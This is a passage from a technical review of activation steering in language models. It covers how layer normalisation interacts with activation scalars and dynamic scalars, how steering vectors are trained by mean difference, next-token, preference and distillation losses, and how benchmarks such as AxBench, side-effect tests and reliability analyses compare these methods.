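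Adding a learned offset removes this last restriction. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains a scaling vector and an offset vector for attention heads, with a gate for each vector that determines how much of it to apply. Separate gates worked better than one shared gate, which suggests that some heads need a change of scale and others a change of content. The drawback is that the edit can then introduce content that the model didn't compute.

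### What layer normalisation does to a scalar

The attention part and the MLP of each layer read a normalised copy of the residual stream. In GPT-2 this step is layer normalisation, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write as

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b

where μ is the mean of the entries of x, σ is their standard deviation (with a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), γ and b are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean.

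Multiplying x by a positive number k also multiplies μ and σ by k, so k cancels and the next block receives almost exactly the same input as before. If k is negative, the block receives the normalised vector with its sign reversed, and if k is zero, it receives only b. With mild scalars, the factor 1 + βα stays positive, so the first case applies.

The scaling still has an effect because the stream also bypasses the block. The block adds a to the scaled stream kx, and the next normalisation removes the overall length of kx + a, so the result is the same as for x + a/k. Multiplying the stream by k is therefore equivalent to dividing everything that later blocks add at that position by k.

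Take x = (4, 0) and a = (0, 2):

| Edit | Stream after the block | Ratio of old content to new |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 2 : 1 |
| Double the stream before the block | (8, 2) | 4 : 1 |
| Halve the stream before the block | (2, 2) | 1 : 1 |
| Double the block's output | (4, 4) | 1 : 1 |

Halving the stream and doubling the block's output give vectors with the same direction, so the next block produces the same output for both. But halving the stream also doubles the relative weight of every later addition, which doubling one block's output does not do.

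Research on transformer design relies on the same relationship. *DeepLoop* (2026) derives the factor of 1/k for RMSNorm when the addition is small compared with the scaled stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that this relationship weakens the later layers of ordinary models. The stream tends to grow as layers add to it, and a block receives no information about the stream's length, so an addition that would considerably change the direction of a short stream may hardly change the direction of a long one.

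Normalisation also affects the gradients used to train the scalars. The gradient for a scalar on the stream is β times the dot product of the activation and the loss gradient at that activation. Because the next block normalises its input, lengthening the stream doesn't change that block's output. The path through the block therefore contributes nothing to the dot product, and the whole training signal comes from the copy of the stream that bypasses the block.

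The gradient with respect to the stream shrinks as the stream grows. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) tested this at token positions with unusually large activations by removing large entries one at a time. The size of the gradient multiplied by the size of the stream stayed roughly constant. A steering vector of fixed length therefore has less effect where the stream is long. A scalar compensates because when the stream is twice as long, the gradient halves but the shift βαh doubles.

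Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of direction and length in seven larger models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. At a layer three quarters of the way through each model, they turned the residual stream towards a direction for a concept such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, then multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The length had little effect on the concept, as task scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. But with the strongest steering, raising the factor from 1.0 to 1.2 divided perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by about 1.8.

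Positive rescaling barely changes what the next block computes, so this benefit must come mostly from the changed balance between the steered stream and later additions. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for information other than the concept. Alternatively, later layers may respond badly to the unusual direction, and the longer stream may dilute their response. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also covered only small changes in length on already-steered streams, so it is weaker evidence about rescaling a stream in an ordinary run.

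The linear example also needs a correction, because contributions to the logits add up exactly only while the scale of the final normalisation is fixed, as it is in the formula in *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025). Scaling a component changes the stream's length, and so changes the number the normalisation divides by. This division affects both answers equally, so apart from the fixed bias b, it cannot change which answer has the higher logit. It can change the difference between the two logits, and so whether the edit reaches its margin.

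Treating the normalisation scale as fixed can cause a large error. Baroni and colleagues used a fixed scale to calculate each attention head's contribution to the logits in GPT-2 Small. They compared this with the change in the logits when they removed the head's output from the final stream and recalculated the normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average effect. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without the varying scale, which eliminated the error but made the models perform slightly worse. In such a model, a scalar on the stream would change the next block's input, so the scalar heatmap would need a different interpretation from the original model's.

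### Reading a heatmap of scalars

Stoehr and colleagues display the scalars as a grid of token positions and layers. In one example from GPT2-XL, the right answer is "Tom" and the wrong one is "Anne". The scalars on the residual stream are positive at "Tom" around layers 15 to 20 and negative at "Anne". The edit may amplify the signal from "Tom", which would make it easier for attention heads at the end of the prompt to pick up.

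Layer normalisation rules out the simplest version of this account, because an attention head in layer 16 reads a normalised copy of the stream at "Tom", which barely changes when layer 15 doubles the stream. Instead, the scalar makes whatever layers 16 and above add at "Tom" dilute the existing content less, so that content makes up a larger share of the vector that heads from layer 17 onwards read. At "Anne", the negative scalars have the opposite effect, and later additions replace the older content sooner.

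A positive scalar on the stream can therefore be evidence about later layers. Suppose that the stream at the last position favours Berlin by layer 30 and that layers 31 to 40 then add content favouring Paris. Scaling up the stream at layer 30 helps Berlin outweigh that later content, so the heatmap shows a positive scalar at layer 30 even though the components it counteracts are in layers 31 to 40. A positive scalar on an attention or MLP output is easier to localise, because it increases that one block's share of the stream.

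Scalars on the stream also compound. If the factor is 1.1 at each layer from 15 to 20, content from before layer 15 grows by 1.1⁶ = 1.77, while anything that layer 20 adds grows by only 1.1. Modest scalars across a band of layers can have the same effect as one strong scalar, and the L1 penalty may leave only a few cells nonzero among several that would have nearly the same effect. A positive factor at the last layer has no effect on the answer because the final normalisation removes it, so the L1 penalty should push that scalar to zero whatever the layer computes.

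### Scalars that depend on the activation

Fixed scalars cannot follow a word that moves. If training finds a large scalar for "Tom" at position 5, the same scalar applies to whatever stands at position 5 in the next prompt, and a longer prompt has positions with no scalar at all. Stoehr and colleagues solve this by calculating each scalar from the activation itself:

α = g · h/‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and g is a learned vector with as many entries as h. Each layer and site has its own g, which all token positions share. The method is called DynScalar, short for dynamic activation scaling.

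The dot product measures how far the activation points in the direction of g. Let g = (1, −0.5). The activation (3, 4) has length 5, so its normalised form is (0.6, 0.8) and its scalar is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At β = 1, the activation becomes (3.6, 4.8). The activation (4, −3) has a scalar of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and becomes (8.4, −6.3). The formula uses only the activation's direction, so doubling an activation doesn't change its scalar, and the scalar's absolute value can't exceed the length of g.

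In effect, g detects activations that matter to the task, and the edit strengthens or weakens them. The model applies g at every position, so it works on prompts of any length and can find the relevant word wherever it appears. In GPT2-Small, Stoehr and colleagues found that the scalars picked out the correct answer's token even when it moved to a different position.

This flexibility requires more parameters. One site in GPT2-XL needs 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 parameters for prompts of any length, compared with 912 fixed scalars for a prompt of 19 tokens. Training uses the same loss, but the L1 penalty now applies to the entries of g. A sparse g may still rescale the activations at every position, so minimality no longer means that the edit touches few places. As with fixed scalars, each activation can move only along its own axis.

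Dynamic scalars can be applied to prompts of any length, but they may not succeed on every prompt. Stoehr and colleagues trained fixed and dynamic scalars on the capital-city prompts in GPT2-Small and measured effectiveness with a margin of zero, where 0 is a perfect score. On new prompts of the same form, dynamic scalars scored −0.30 and fixed ones −1.57. On a differently worded template of the same length, the scores were −2.10 and −2.66. A dynamic scalar that works well for one wording may therefore miss much of what matters in another. The comparison used the same training weights for all methods, which may have suited some better than others.

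A simpler way to handle inputs of any length is to use the same constant scalar at every position, as Lee and colleagues do for attention heads. They can multiply this scalar into the model's weights after training, so the edited model runs as fast as the original. This doesn't work for dynamic scalars, which the model must calculate for each token.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence against prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, also calculates its scalars from the input. For each selected attention head, it uses the query at a given position, the vector that determines which positions the head attends to from there. DynScalar instead uses the activation that the edit rescales. In AttentionSwitch, a preset constant controls how strongly a head can be rescaled, and the method edits only the prompt's tokens, not those the model generates in its answer.

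## How are steering vectors trained, and how well do they work?

Unlike a scalar, a steering vector can move an activation in any direction. The training data and the loss determine that direction. Researchers use the simplest method, which has no loss, as the baseline for methods that have one.

### The difference between two averages

To build a mean-difference vector, a researcher runs the model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that don't, averages the activations of each set at one layer, and subtracts:

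v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

One of the behaviours in Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, is short-sighted choice. A prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options A and B. One copy ends with the letter for the immediate payment, and the other with the letter for the later one. Braun records the activation at the final letter of each copy in layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, and averages the difference between the two copies over 250 such prompts. Adding this average difference to the layer's output should make the model more inclined to take the money now.

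Averaging removes whatever varies from prompt to prompt. If two pairs of prompts give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their mean is (2, 0), which keeps only the part they share. A few hundred pairs are plenty. For most of Braun's 36 behaviours, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the vector from 500. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.)

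The method takes little compute, but none of its steps use the model's output. It finds a direction in which two sets of activations differ, and later layers may make little use of that direction. In training, gradient descent instead adjusts v to bring the output closer to a target, while the model stays frozen, as with scalars.

### Training on text

The earliest target was a single sentence. Subramani, Suresh and Peters, whose 2022 experiments introduced the term "steering vector", trained v to minimise

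loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens, v)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the chosen sentence. In a retrospective, Subramani (2026), *Harnessing the Latent Space*, reports how well this worked at different places in the smallest GPT-2. The measure was BLEU, a word-overlap score that reaches 100 for an exact match. A vector added in layer 6 at the first position alone scored 99.8. Adding the vector to the token embeddings at every position scored only 34, and adding it just before the unembedding scored 7.

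These vectors can hold a lot of information, including content that the model had no tendency to produce. In an earlier experiment on LSTMs, an older kind of language model, Subramani and colleagues trained vectors to produce sequences of randomly drawn tokens. The largest model reproduced sequences of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. Ordinary sentences were easier to recover, so the vectors also made use of what the model had learned.

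To steer towards a sentiment rather than a fixed sentence, Subramani and colleagues averaged the trained vectors of positive restaurant reviews and subtracted the average for negative ones. "The desserts were very bland" came out unchanged at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but at 1.5 "bland" became "tasty". Steering towards negative sentiment gave less clean results, with "the taste is excellent!" eventually becoming "the taste is bitter and bitter".

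Most later work trains one vector on many responses at once, so that it has to work for any prompt. The loss is the one used in ordinary fine-tuning, next-token prediction:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y, v)

Here x is an instruction and y is a response that shows the desired behaviour. For the benchmark *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 72 such responses for each of 500 concepts. For the concept "Golden Gate Bridge", each response follows its instruction and also mentions the bridge.

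A vector can lower this loss without learning much about the bridge, for instance by making the model write more like GPT-4o mini. Training on preference pairs removes that shortcut. Each instruction now comes with two responses, one with the concept and one without. In its standard form, the loss called SimPO (simple preference optimisation) is

loss = −log σ(a(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻) − m)

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average log-probabilities per token of the two responses, a and m are constants, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Let a = 2, m = 0.5, ℓ⁺ = −1.2 and ℓ⁻ = −1.0. The loss is then 1.24. A vector that raises both log-probabilities by 0.3 improves next-token prediction but leaves the preference loss at 1.24. Raising only ℓ⁺ by 0.3 reduces it to 0.85. But so does lowering ℓ⁺ by 0.3 and ℓ⁻ by 0.6, which makes both responses less probable. Preference training therefore focuses the vector on the concept and offers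 less protection for the quality of the text.

Stoehr and colleagues also trained vectors with the loss they designed for scalars, which permits a direct comparison of the two.

### Copying a model trained by reinforcement learning

Steering vectors can also be trained by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning a few fixed vectors can reproduce. The teachers had been trained with reinforcement learning on maths, science, coding or instruction-following tasks whose answers a program can check. Each student was the same model before that training, with its weights frozen and one trainable vector for each of a set of layers. Each vector was the same for every input and token position. The five models tested had 1.5 to 14 billion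 parameters, and the vectors were usually trained for layers 5 to 20. In Qwen3-4B, this gives 16 vectors of 2,560 numbers each, or 40,960 trainable numbers, about one for every 100,000 weights.

Cai and colleagues used two losses. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the responses and the student trains on them by next-token prediction. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and the loss for each response is

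Σ [log P_student(yₜ) − log P_teacher(yₜ)]

The average of this loss over the student's responses is the KL divergence D(student‖teacher). If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.25, the token adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss, and training makes that token less likely. The advantage is that the student gets feedback on text it would write itself, including its mistakes.

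On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning raised a score from 50 to 60, the vectors would raise it past 58.5. The on-policy scores come from the training problems, so they could overstate performance on new problems. However, Cai and colleagues scored the off-policy runs on held-out problems, and recovery was about as high.

The vectors did much worse with teachers that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and in some settings the student collapsed. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the distance between teacher and student. They compared the vectors with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices. All three did about equally well when the teacher's text was close to what the student would write. When it was further away, full fine-tuning did best and the vectors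 did worst. Their explanation is that a distant teacher requires different corrections for different inputs, which a fixed vector cannot provide. A difference in the number of trainable parameters would also explain this ranking, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

A second experiment does separate them, for a different failure. When Cai and colleagues trained a vector at a single layer, it worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output. LoRA and full fine-tuning of the same single layer worked at every depth. The training signal wasn't weaker near the output, since the gradients there were about as large as elsewhere. So they replaced the fixed vector v with

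v · σ(a · h)

where a is a second learned vector and σ turns the dot product into a coefficient between 0 and 1. The direction is still the same for all tokens, but the amount added now depends on the activation. This improved performance at all four of the late layers they tested. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant coefficient did not bring the improvement, so the benefit came from the dependence on the input. Allowing 16 directions, each with its own coefficient, brought performance close to that of full fine-tuning.

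The learned vectors suggest why late layers need this. Cai and colleagues multiplied each vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it directly makes more likely. For vectors from lower and middle layers, these were jumbled word fragments, much as for random directions. For vectors near the output, they were "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively". "Wait" is useful at some points in a model's reasoning, but a fixed vector makes it more likely at every token. A vector added earlier passes through many more layers, which can turn the same shift into different effects in different contexts. The coefficients are consistent with this explanation. They were spread between 0 and 1 in the middle layers but clustered near 0 and 1 close to the output, as if switching the vector off or on.

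Cai and colleagues then tested whether other directions in the model also work. After training one set of vectors, they trained a second set that had to be orthogonal to the first at every layer, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on. They tested each set alone. On science questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0%. Many directions therefore work, though the first works best. In larger models, the later sets came even closer to the first set's accuracy.

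The directions are not arbitrary, though. Vectors trained on the same task were similar across teachers trained in different ways and across the two distillation losses. Among physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, training on one subject helped more with another when their vectors were more similar (R² = 0.91, though from only six pairs). The 10% of directions in which the base model's activations vary most held only 1% to 2% of the vectors' squared length, compared with 10% for a random vector. When Cai and colleagues confined the vectors to the top 30% of directions by variance, accuracy barely improved over the base model.

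In reinforcement learning runs that later collapsed, the shift in activations began to spread into the high-variance directions before the scores fell. Cai and colleagues kept training stable for 2,000 steps by removing the part of the gradient in those directions when the spread began. Removing random or low-variance directions gave little benefit.

All of these tasks have answers that a program can check. The study did not test whether fixed vectors can reproduce training on human preferences, long sequences of actions or open-ended writing.

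### How to score steered text

Open-ended text needs a different kind of evaluation, because a model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence has taken up the concept and become useless. In *AxBench*, a language model therefore judges each response on three scales from 0 to 2: how well it includes the concept (c), how well it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

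3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33.

How well steering works depends heavily on its strength. Wu and colleagues tested 14 strengths and found that stronger steering always made models follow instructions less well. Concept scores kept rising with strength in later layers, but in earlier layers they rose and then fell. To avoid choosing the strength on the test data, they split ten instructions per concept in half, picked the best strength on one half and reported the score on the other.

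Wu and colleagues compared the methods at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The average scores were 0.89 for prompting, 0.62 for LoRA and 0.24 for mean-difference vectors. Vectors trained by next-token prediction scored lowest, at 0.03. Their own method, ReFT-r1, was the best steering-vector method, at 0.54. It trains a single direction to detect the concept through its dot product with the activations and to produce the concept when added to them. During training, the steering strength depends on how strongly the direction detects the concept in the text.

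A direction that detects a concept well can still do little to make a model produce it. Wu and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns a direction to tell texts with the concept from texts without it. Given one text of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly about 94% of the time, as did the mean-difference vector. But when Wu and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations, its steering score was 0.10, less than half that of the mean-difference vector.

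### Learning the strength

Next-token training failed in *AxBench* mainly because Wu and colleagues trained the vectors at a fixed strength of 1 and then used them at other strengths. A later method, RePS, varied the strength during training. Doing so with the same next-token loss raised the score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.02 to 0.79. Each new vector still required a search for its best strength, which takes hundreds of generated responses.

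Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, make the strength a trainable parameter. The edit is still h + βv, but gradient descent now adjusts both β and v. The difficulty is that one of them can end up doing all the learning. A training step changes βv by

Δβ · v + β · Δv + Δβ · Δv

and Bao and colleagues want all three terms to stay at a useful size however wide the model is.

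Suppose that activations have 2,500 entries. The entries of the direction v start at about 1/√2500 = 0.02 and the strength β starts at about √2500 = 50, so each entry of βv is about 1. The Adam optimiser changes each parameter by roughly its learning rate at every step. If both learning rates are 0.01, the update to β changes each entry of βv by about 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, while the update to v changes it by about 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so the strength contributes almost nothing to the learning. With a learning rate of 5 for β and 0.002 for v, both changes are about 0.1. In general, the learning rate for β should grow with the square root of the width, and the rate for v should shrink by the same factor.

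The theory specifies how these settings should change with width but not their values for a given model. Bao and colleagues found the constants by grid search, and the scores were very sensitive to them. But the search is needed only once per layer of a model, and the same settings are then used for every concept.

They also add the vector only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, whereas most methods add it at every token of the prompt and the response. The vector then affects the response indirectly, because attention heads at later positions read from those four tokens.

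*AxBench* scores at one layer of each model show what each change contributed:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Next-token loss, strength fixed at 1 in training | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
| Next-token loss, varied strength | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Next-token loss, learned strength | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
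| Preference loss, varied strength | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Preference loss, learned strength | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Preference loss, learned strength, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Preference pairs beat next-token prediction in every matching comparison. Learning the strength helped in five cases out of six and made almost no difference in the other. The best vectors now score higher than prompting on the smallest and largest models, although on Gemma-2-9B prompting keeps a clear lead. (The scores for the 32-billion-parameter model cover 100 concepts, and the others cover 500.)

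Vectors from sparse autoencoders have also improved. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, can serve as a steering vector once someone works out what it represents. In the original benchmark, these features scored 0.17 on average. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that many of them were mislabelled. They relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B by checking which ones were active on Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, such as "baseball". With labels from several of the forums, steering did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

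This was an easier test than the original. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because a tag is a simpler concept than many of those in *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their result shows that well-chosen features can steer a model, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a good feature for it.

Jørgensen and Hansen also question the judge's scores. The judge gave several responses a concept score of 0 even though they were clearly about the intended topic or one very close to it. In a small trial, students rated responses somewhat more generously than the language model did. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favours one method over another, so the rankings are probably more reliable than the absolute scores.

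### The cost to other abilities

A response can be fluent and relevant and still be wrong, and *AxBench* doesn't check for that. Bao and colleagues therefore gave steered models short versions of two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 50 concepts, with vectors trained by next-token prediction:

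| | Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.0 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 62.1 | 88.6 | 63.8 | 93.4 |
| Vector at every token | 54.2 | 8.6 | 41.1 | 6.6 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 55.4 | 68.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |

Steering at every token almost eliminated the models' ability to do arithmetic. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to bring an unrelated concept into its working, but prompting, which required the same thing, lowered scores by only about 4 percentage points. With vectors applied at every token, preference training lowered MMLU scores further, to 41.3 on Gemma-2-9B and 39.2 on Qwen2.5-32B. This is consistent with a weakness of preference training, whose loss function can fall even when the vector makes both responses less probable.

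A vector can edit every token without harming the model. The vectors of Cai and colleagues act at every token, in 16 layers at once, and make models better at maths. These vectors were trained to match a more capable version of the same model, so damaging the model's reasoning would have increased the loss. The concept vectors had no such target. So a vector's side effects seem to depend a good deal on whether the training data would reveal them.

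When prompts grew to about 1,000 tokens, vectors applied to only four tokens scored lower on concept steering than full-length ones in both Gemma models, though not in Qwen2.5-32B. Vectors have one clear advantage over prompting, which is that they better resist instructions designed to suppress the concept. When Bao and colleagues added such instructions, prompting was the easiest method to defeat and full-length vectors were the hardest.

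### Inputs that move the wrong way

All of these scores are averages, which can hide inputs on which a vector has the opposite of the intended effect. Braun measured this for mean-difference vectors on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each of 500 test questions per set, Braun compared the logit difference between the two answers with and without steering. The vectors worked on average, but they made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

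Two measurements on the training activations predict which behaviours will be hard to steer. The first is how closely the differences agree in direction. The differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) from earlier each have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with their mean, (2, 0). The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) are just as long, but they mostly cancel, and each has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with their mean, (1, 0). Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer questions that steering shifted in the wrong direction.

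Cancellation also shortens the mean vector. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were on average about twice as long as the mean vector, and for the least steerable, more than four times as long. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities with the mean vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. So even for the most steerable behaviours, the differences are far from sharing a single direction.

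The other predictor is how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun projects every activation onto the line through the two means and calculates

d′ = (distance between the means) / (typical spread within a set)

If the means are at −1 and 1 and each set has a standard deviation of 0.5, then d′ = 4 and the sets hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, then d′ = 1 and, for bell-shaped distributions, a random activation from the positive set is further along the line than one from the negative set only 76% of the time. Behaviours with a higher d′ were more steerable.

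Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Cai and colleagues, using a different method, also found that a fixed vector fails when different inputs need different corrections. But steering may also fail because the mean difference is a bad choice of direction and a better one exists. Braun trained classifiers on the activations and found directions that completely separated the two sets, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence for a better steering direction, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and when there are more dimensions than data points, a classifier can nearly always find a perfect separation, even a meaningless one.

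The evidence comes from one model, one method of building vectors, and questions with two possible answers. It is also correlational, as Braun points out, and both predictors may reflect some other property of how the model represents a behaviour. Braun expects similar results for trained vectors that add a fixed shift, but did not test them systematically.

Better prompts did not solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Yet the seven kinds were about equally effective on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Each kind moved the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of the questions.

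Directional agreement can help to predict which behaviours will be steerable with a given kind of prompt, but it can't be used to choose between kinds of prompt. In this comparison, prompts with instructions produced differences that agreed much more closely, but the vectors built from them were no more reliable. This is probably because every pair contained the same two contrasting instructions, which shift the activations in much the same way each time, whether or not that shift has much to do with the behaviour.

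## Do a few scalars steer as well as full vectors?

Stoehr and colleagues trained activation scalars and steering vectors with the same three-term loss, prompts and intervention points. They conclude that scalars perform "comparably" with vectors in effectiveness and faithfulness while needing far fewer parameters. Their results support the parameter claim more clearly than the performance claim.

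### The head-to-head comparison

The two tasks are the capital-city conflict and a form of indirect object identification, which uses prompts such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to", where Anne is correct and Tom is wrong. The experiments covered GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the main comparison used only GPT2-Small, which has 12 layers and activations with 768 entries. Both kinds of edit acted on the attention and MLP outputs at every layer and token position.

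The margin m and the weights λ_F and λ_M each took the values 0, 1, 10 and 100. A full grid of these has 64 settings, and each setting produces one set of scalars and one set of vectors. To compare so many results on two goals at once, Stoehr and colleagues used a Pareto front. A result is on the front if no other result is at least as good on both goals and better on one. Here are five invented results, with 0 as the best score in each column:

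| | Effectiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Scalars, setting 1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Scalars, setting 2 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Vectors, setting 1 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Vectors, setting 2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Vectors, setting 3 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

The last result is off the front because vectors with setting 2 beat it on both goals. The other four are on the front because any result that beats one of them on one goal does worse on the other.

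In the real experiment, each method supplied about half of the points on the front for effectiveness and faithfulness. Neither method therefore dominates the other, but they may not perform equally well at a particular level of faithfulness. The invented front is also split evenly, yet a user who needs a faithfulness of at least −0.5 can get an effectiveness of −0.8 with vectors and only −1.5 with scalars.

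Vectors were generally more effective than scalars on the training prompts, but their effectiveness dropped more on the test prompts. High effectiveness in training was also associated with low faithfulness on the test prompts. Stoehr and colleagues interpret both patterns as signs of overfitting, which is plausible given how many parameters the vectors have. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, the method uses 912 scalars, while vectors at the same places have 912 × 1,600 = 1,459,200 entries.

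Scalars made up about 85% of the points on the Pareto front for effectiveness and minimality. However, the minimality measure favours them because it counts parameters rather than the places edited. In GPT2-Small, a 19-token prompt has 2 × 12 × 19 = 456 places to intervene. Editing all of them with scalars uses 456 parameters, while editing just one with a steering vector can use 768, so the single edit would count as less minimal. Counting the places with a noticeable edit would better test whether scalars localise a behaviour more sharply than vectors do.

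The L1 penalty also penalizes steering vectors much more than scalars at the same λ_M. Suppose the 768 entries of an activation have an average absolute value of 0.5. Scaling the activation by α = 0.1 adds 0.1 to the L1 term, but the steering vector that makes the same change adds 0.1 × 768 × 0.5 = 38.4. A vector in another direction may need a smaller change, but its penalty is still much larger. Three quarters of the grid has a nonzero λ_M, so the even split on effectiveness and faithfulness may understate what vectors can do.

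### One setting in detail

Stoehr and colleagues also compared the methods at one shared setting, after training each on the capital-city task in GPT2-Small. The scores are for effectiveness with a margin of zero:

| | Training prompts | Test prompts | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scalars | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Dynamic scalars | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

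Each score is the sum, in logits, of the shortfalls at β = 1 and β = −1. If a prompt's score is −1.57 and it falls short at only one of these values, the unwanted answer there is e^1.57 ≈ 4.8 times as probable as the wanted one. At −0.12, it is 1.13 times as probable. The reported scores are averages over prompts, so −0.12 could also come from one prompt in ten falling short by 1.2 logits while the rest succeed.

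At this setting, fixed scalars steer much worse than vectors on prompts like those in training. The scalars' average shortfall on test prompts is 13 times that of the vectors. The scalars already do badly on their training prompts, and the vectors do only 0.06 worse on test prompts than on training prompts, so overfitting doesn't explain the difference.

The table lacks a baseline for the unedited model. Without an edit, the logit difference d is the same in both directions, so one direction succeeds and the other falls short by |d|. The unedited model would therefore score minus the average of |d|. Fixed scalars would have removed about half of the shortfall if that average were 3 logits on the test prompts, but almost none if it were 1.6. On the new template, an edit could score worse than no edit.

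The table also leaves out faithfulness. Vectors may have been more effective because they disturbed other tokens more, in which case scalars could still compete with vectors when side effects are equally small. That would reconcile the table with the Pareto front. But the shared training settings may also suit vectors better. Stoehr and colleagues report that the learning rate, the number of epochs and the starting noise strongly influence the results, and the best values for 456 scalars need not be the best for 350,208 vector entries.

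The dynamic scalars help to explain why fixed scalars do badly. Like fixed scalars, they only rescale activations, but each scalar depends on the activation it multiplies. On test prompts they close 1.27 logits (88%) of the 1.45-logit gap between fixed scalars and vectors, so most of the gap doesn't come from being unable to add a new direction. Fixed scalars may do badly because they have too few parameters (dynamic scalars have 18,432 here) or because they can't adapt to the prompt. The result supports the narrower claim that rescaling activations can be enough to flip answers on a simple task.

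All three methods do much worse on the new template, and the vectors lose most of their advantage over fixed scalars. Their remaining advantage is surprising, since each vector belongs to a fixed position and the important words have moved. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that much of the steering happens at the last position, where the model produces its answer whatever the template. In support of this, they found that scalars on the attention heads at only the last position were highly effective in Pythia-1.4b.

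### Which part of a vector can be interpreted

If a steering vector reveals something about the model, training it again should give a similar vector. Stoehr and colleagues trained vectors at the residual stream after each layer of GPT2-XL, five times on the same prompt. The directions were different every time. The changes in length were more consistent, and the vectors that grew most were at token positions similar to those the scalars highlight.

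They measured the consistency of the lengths with the Kendall correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. If one fit ranks three places A, B, C by length and another ranks them A, C, B, the fits agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, so the correlation is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

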